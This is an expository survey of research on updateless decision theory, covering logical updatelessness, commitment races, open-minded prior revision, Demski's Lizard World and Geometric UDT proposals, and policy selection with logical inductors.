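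Ignoring a known digit of pi is stranger than ignoring the result of a coin toss. The coin could have landed the other way, but the digit could not have been different, and an agent with unlimited computing power would never have been uncertain about it. The natural point from which to choose a policy for a coin is just before the toss. For a digit of pi, the agent has to choose how much thinking to do first. Her beliefs will be poor if she thinks too little, but she will already know the digit if she thinks too long.

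In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists both parts of this difficulty among the unsolved problems. Agents can race to commit before thinking as well as before observing, and nobody has a clear way to make logical updatelessness work.

### Ignoring observations but using every calculation

One reader of Soto's post suggested that the agent choose its policy without updating on what it observes, but using everything it can calculate. It would pay Omega when Omega used a coin, but not when Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had calculated. This gives the agent no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the reader expected it to stop commitment races from pushing the agent to commit based on its earliest and least informed thoughts.

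The reader accepted that such an agent would lose money in some cases, such as when it gets only $1,000 from the predictor it can out-think. But he doubted that these cases were common, and thought the agent could often arrange a commitment when it expected such a case.

Soto questioned whether the line is sharp enough. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that there is no clean division between truths of logic and truths about the world. The reader answered that the division is clear enough for a program with a prior and an input channel, because the program can tell an input from a step in its own calculation. Another reader distinguished the two kinds of truth by pointing out that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about pi, but not about how a coin will land.

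His other objection is harder to answer. Even if everyone draws the line in the same place, some agents may still try to gain by thinking less than their opponents. An opponent that uses all its calculations will work out what they have committed to and give in. It could commit in advance to resisting them, but it would have to do so before thinking much about them, and the commitment might be a bad one.

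### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that hasn't thought of some important possibility. If it has never occurred to Anna that a driver might be stubborn, her prior gives stubborn drivers no weight, and her policy makes no allowance for them. When a new possibility occurs to an agent, a closed-minded agent keeps its policy, while an open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with had it thought of the possibility, and switches to the policy that looks best from that prior.

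They illustrate this with a game in which Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if he foresees that she would swerve, while a crazy one always goes straight. If *c* is her prior probability that he is crazy, refusing to swerve is worth −10*c* and swerving is worth −1, so she should refuse if *c* is below 1/10.

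At first Alice doesn't know that crazy predictors exist, so she plans to resist. The predictor goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of one half from the start. Resisting is then worth −5, so she swerves. She has revised her prior without counting his going straight as evidence that he is crazy, so she hasn't updated in the usual sense.

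But a normal predictor can foresee this and go straight to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve and got 0. However, a closed-minded Alice crashes into every predictor who really is crazy. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation and also follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

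They leave open how Alice should choose the revised prior. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities she already had. For example, if she thought one kind of driver was twice as common as another, she would still think so after learning of a third. Critics reply that discovering the third kind may be a reason to change her mind about the other two.

An open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if open-mindedness took more computing power, if it feared adopting beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or if others would treat it differently. An agent in a commitment race may well expect to be treated differently, because a fixed policy is easier for an opponent to predict.

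### Learning which prior was right

A prior can also be wrong even if it includes every relevant possibility. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire people who update, and reward visitors who would have refused to pay Omega on Earth. Suppose the reward is $6,000. Under the prior, the expected value of paying Omega is 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and the expected value of refusing is 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000. The agent therefore refuses to pay Omega, even after years of overwhelming evidence that it lives on Earth.

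Dai replied that any agent with a strange prior can have this sort of trouble. Someone might avoid apples all her life because she believes a god will reward her for it after death. Demski agreed, but thought UDT makes the trouble worse. An agent that updates can become less confident in a strange hypothesis as evidence comes in, whereas UDT keeps using its initial probability.

He also describes an Omega that returns every week and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the person would pay. UDT recommends paying forever, since the expected value is equally favorable each time. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish. He expects the doubt to be stronger if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Dai saw nothing wrong with continuing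 to pay.

One condition Demski considers would let the agent stop paying. At any time, the agent would use UDT with a prior updated on everything it had observed up to some earlier date. That date could lag far behind the present, but it would have to keep moving forward without limit. The agent could then pay Omega for a recent coin toss and still eventually learn that it lives on Earth. In the weekly version, it would pay for a while and then stop. Demski uses this condition to show what UDT lacks, but doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

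One objection is that an agent that expects to update will want to rewrite itself so that it doesn't. Demski replies that this is persuasive only if the agent trusts its present prior, and it may have good reason not to. Suppose people build a powerful AI system and want it to use their prior, but they can't tell which of two candidates is theirs, and one would lead to a catastrophe by their standards. They would want the system to find out which prior was theirs and then use it, instead of averaging the two forever.

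A reader gave another reason to doubt that an updateless agent would choose not to modify itself. The decisions of a person who programs an AI system today may correlate with other people's, while the system's decisions a thousand years later may correlate with those of other AI systems. If the system takes its correlations into account, the programmer may not want it to make its own decisions, because her decision doesn't share those correlations. Demski answered that a theorem about self-endorsement could assume that the correlations are the same. The reader agreed that this assumption might be enough for a theorem, but doubted that it was true in practice.

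Soto objected that the agent can't know which revisions of its prior are safe, since somebody might exploit those revisions too. Demski thought the agent could get some of the benefit of each approach by paying Omega only some of the time. Soto replied that for any single decision the agent must still either respond to the information or not.

### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski has suggested that the agent could decide how often to pay by treating the two results of the coin toss as parties to a bargain and choosing the policy that gives the largest product of their final wealth. Suppose Omega will make five visits, all based on the same coin toss, and the agent has $500. The agent would then pay twice, which leaves it with $300 on one result and $20,500 on the other, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero because one party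 has nothing left.

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turns this into a more definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates how much better a policy would do than updating under each one. It then chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains. Under every hypothesis, the chosen policy does at least as well as updating.

His example is an AI system that must learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, each with probability one half. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to learn what they value and then create it, which gives an average value of 95, and UDT follows this policy without difficulty.

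But people who value puppies might also care how many puppies there would have been in the world where people value rainbows, and people who value rainbows might care how many rainbows there would have been in the world where people value puppies. If they care about both worlds equally, making rainbows in both is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making what people value in each is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. *Geometric UDT* guarantees the puppy lovers at least the 90 they would have got from a system that updates.

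One reader thought rainbows were the right answer if people care equally about both worlds. Demski replied that the 50% describes the system's ignorance of what people value, not how much people care about each world.

Demski acknowledges a serious flaw in the proposal. If two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product can then be positive only if some hypothesis is made worse off, so the agent has no reason to prefer an improvement for all the other hypotheses to what it would have done by updating. A broad prior is likely to contain many such pairs.

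### Choosing a policy after a little thought

The last approach is for the agent to think briefly, choose a policy for using whatever it works out later, and then think longer. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) showed that this handles several cases that seem to need logical updatelessness. In Drescher's problem, a predictor with modest computing power may be able to repeat the agent's brief thinking and see that the agent will take one box.

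The agent still has to decide how long to think before choosing a policy. Demski's version uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with further calculation. Early on these probabilities are chaotic, and later they reflect facts that the agent should have ignored. Demski doubted that choosing a stopping point in between would provide the insight he wanted from a real solution. Soto has suggested letting the part that reasons briefly learn too, but much more slowly than the rest of the agent, so that it can eventually change a bad policy.

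In 2025, Demski and colleagues acknowledged that the earliest judgments of an agent like this would be "basically arbitrary". This undermines the usual argument for being updateless, because an agent has little reason to honor commitments it would have made before it had thought about anything.

They want an agent with limited computing power to act as though it had updated whenever that is advantageous, so that a bad early prior does less damage. To use UDT, the agent needs something to count as an observation when it has only been thinking. They propose using the complete list of its current beliefs. But a statement listing all those beliefs would be longer than any statement the agent has assigned a probability to so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat devised a way to extend the agent's probabilities to such long statements.

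Demski and colleagues would add two conditions. The agent's expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations for each. And if it believes that something is true of everything, it should believe it of each particular thing, even when the statement about that thing is too long for it to have considered before. The second condition, which Soto proposed, would help the agent apply what it knows about the consequences of its actions to cases it hasn't examined. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work for such an agent. In an earlier attempt, Soto and Demski produced a version of UDT that they don't consider very good.

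### What would settle the dispute

A theorem could show when an updateless agent can learn. A researcher who writes as Diffractor has unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies aren't too hard to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that there aren't too many facts an agent would do better to ignore. The next step would be to find out whether that assumption holds when agents bargain. If it does, an agent could respond to most of what it learns and lose little.

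Researchers could also test how much performance depends on the prior. They could have programs play Chicken against populations with different numbers of stubborn drivers and drivers who stage crashes, while varying how quickly the programs learn and how long they think before choosing a policy. If the same settings did well against most populations, agents with different priors could adopt them and avoid many conflicts. If the best settings changed sharply between populations, each agent would have to rely on its own guess about whom it will meet, as Soto expects.

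Whether agents should use every calculation they make depends on how often opponents can profit from their thinking too much. Researchers could give one side in a negotiation more computing power, tell the other side, and compare the results with negotiations between sides with equal power. If the side with more power regularly got worse deals, agents would need a way to ignore some of what they work out. If this rarely happened, they could avoid most of the difficulties of logical updatelessness by updating on all their calculations and accepting an occasional loss to a predictor like Drescher's.
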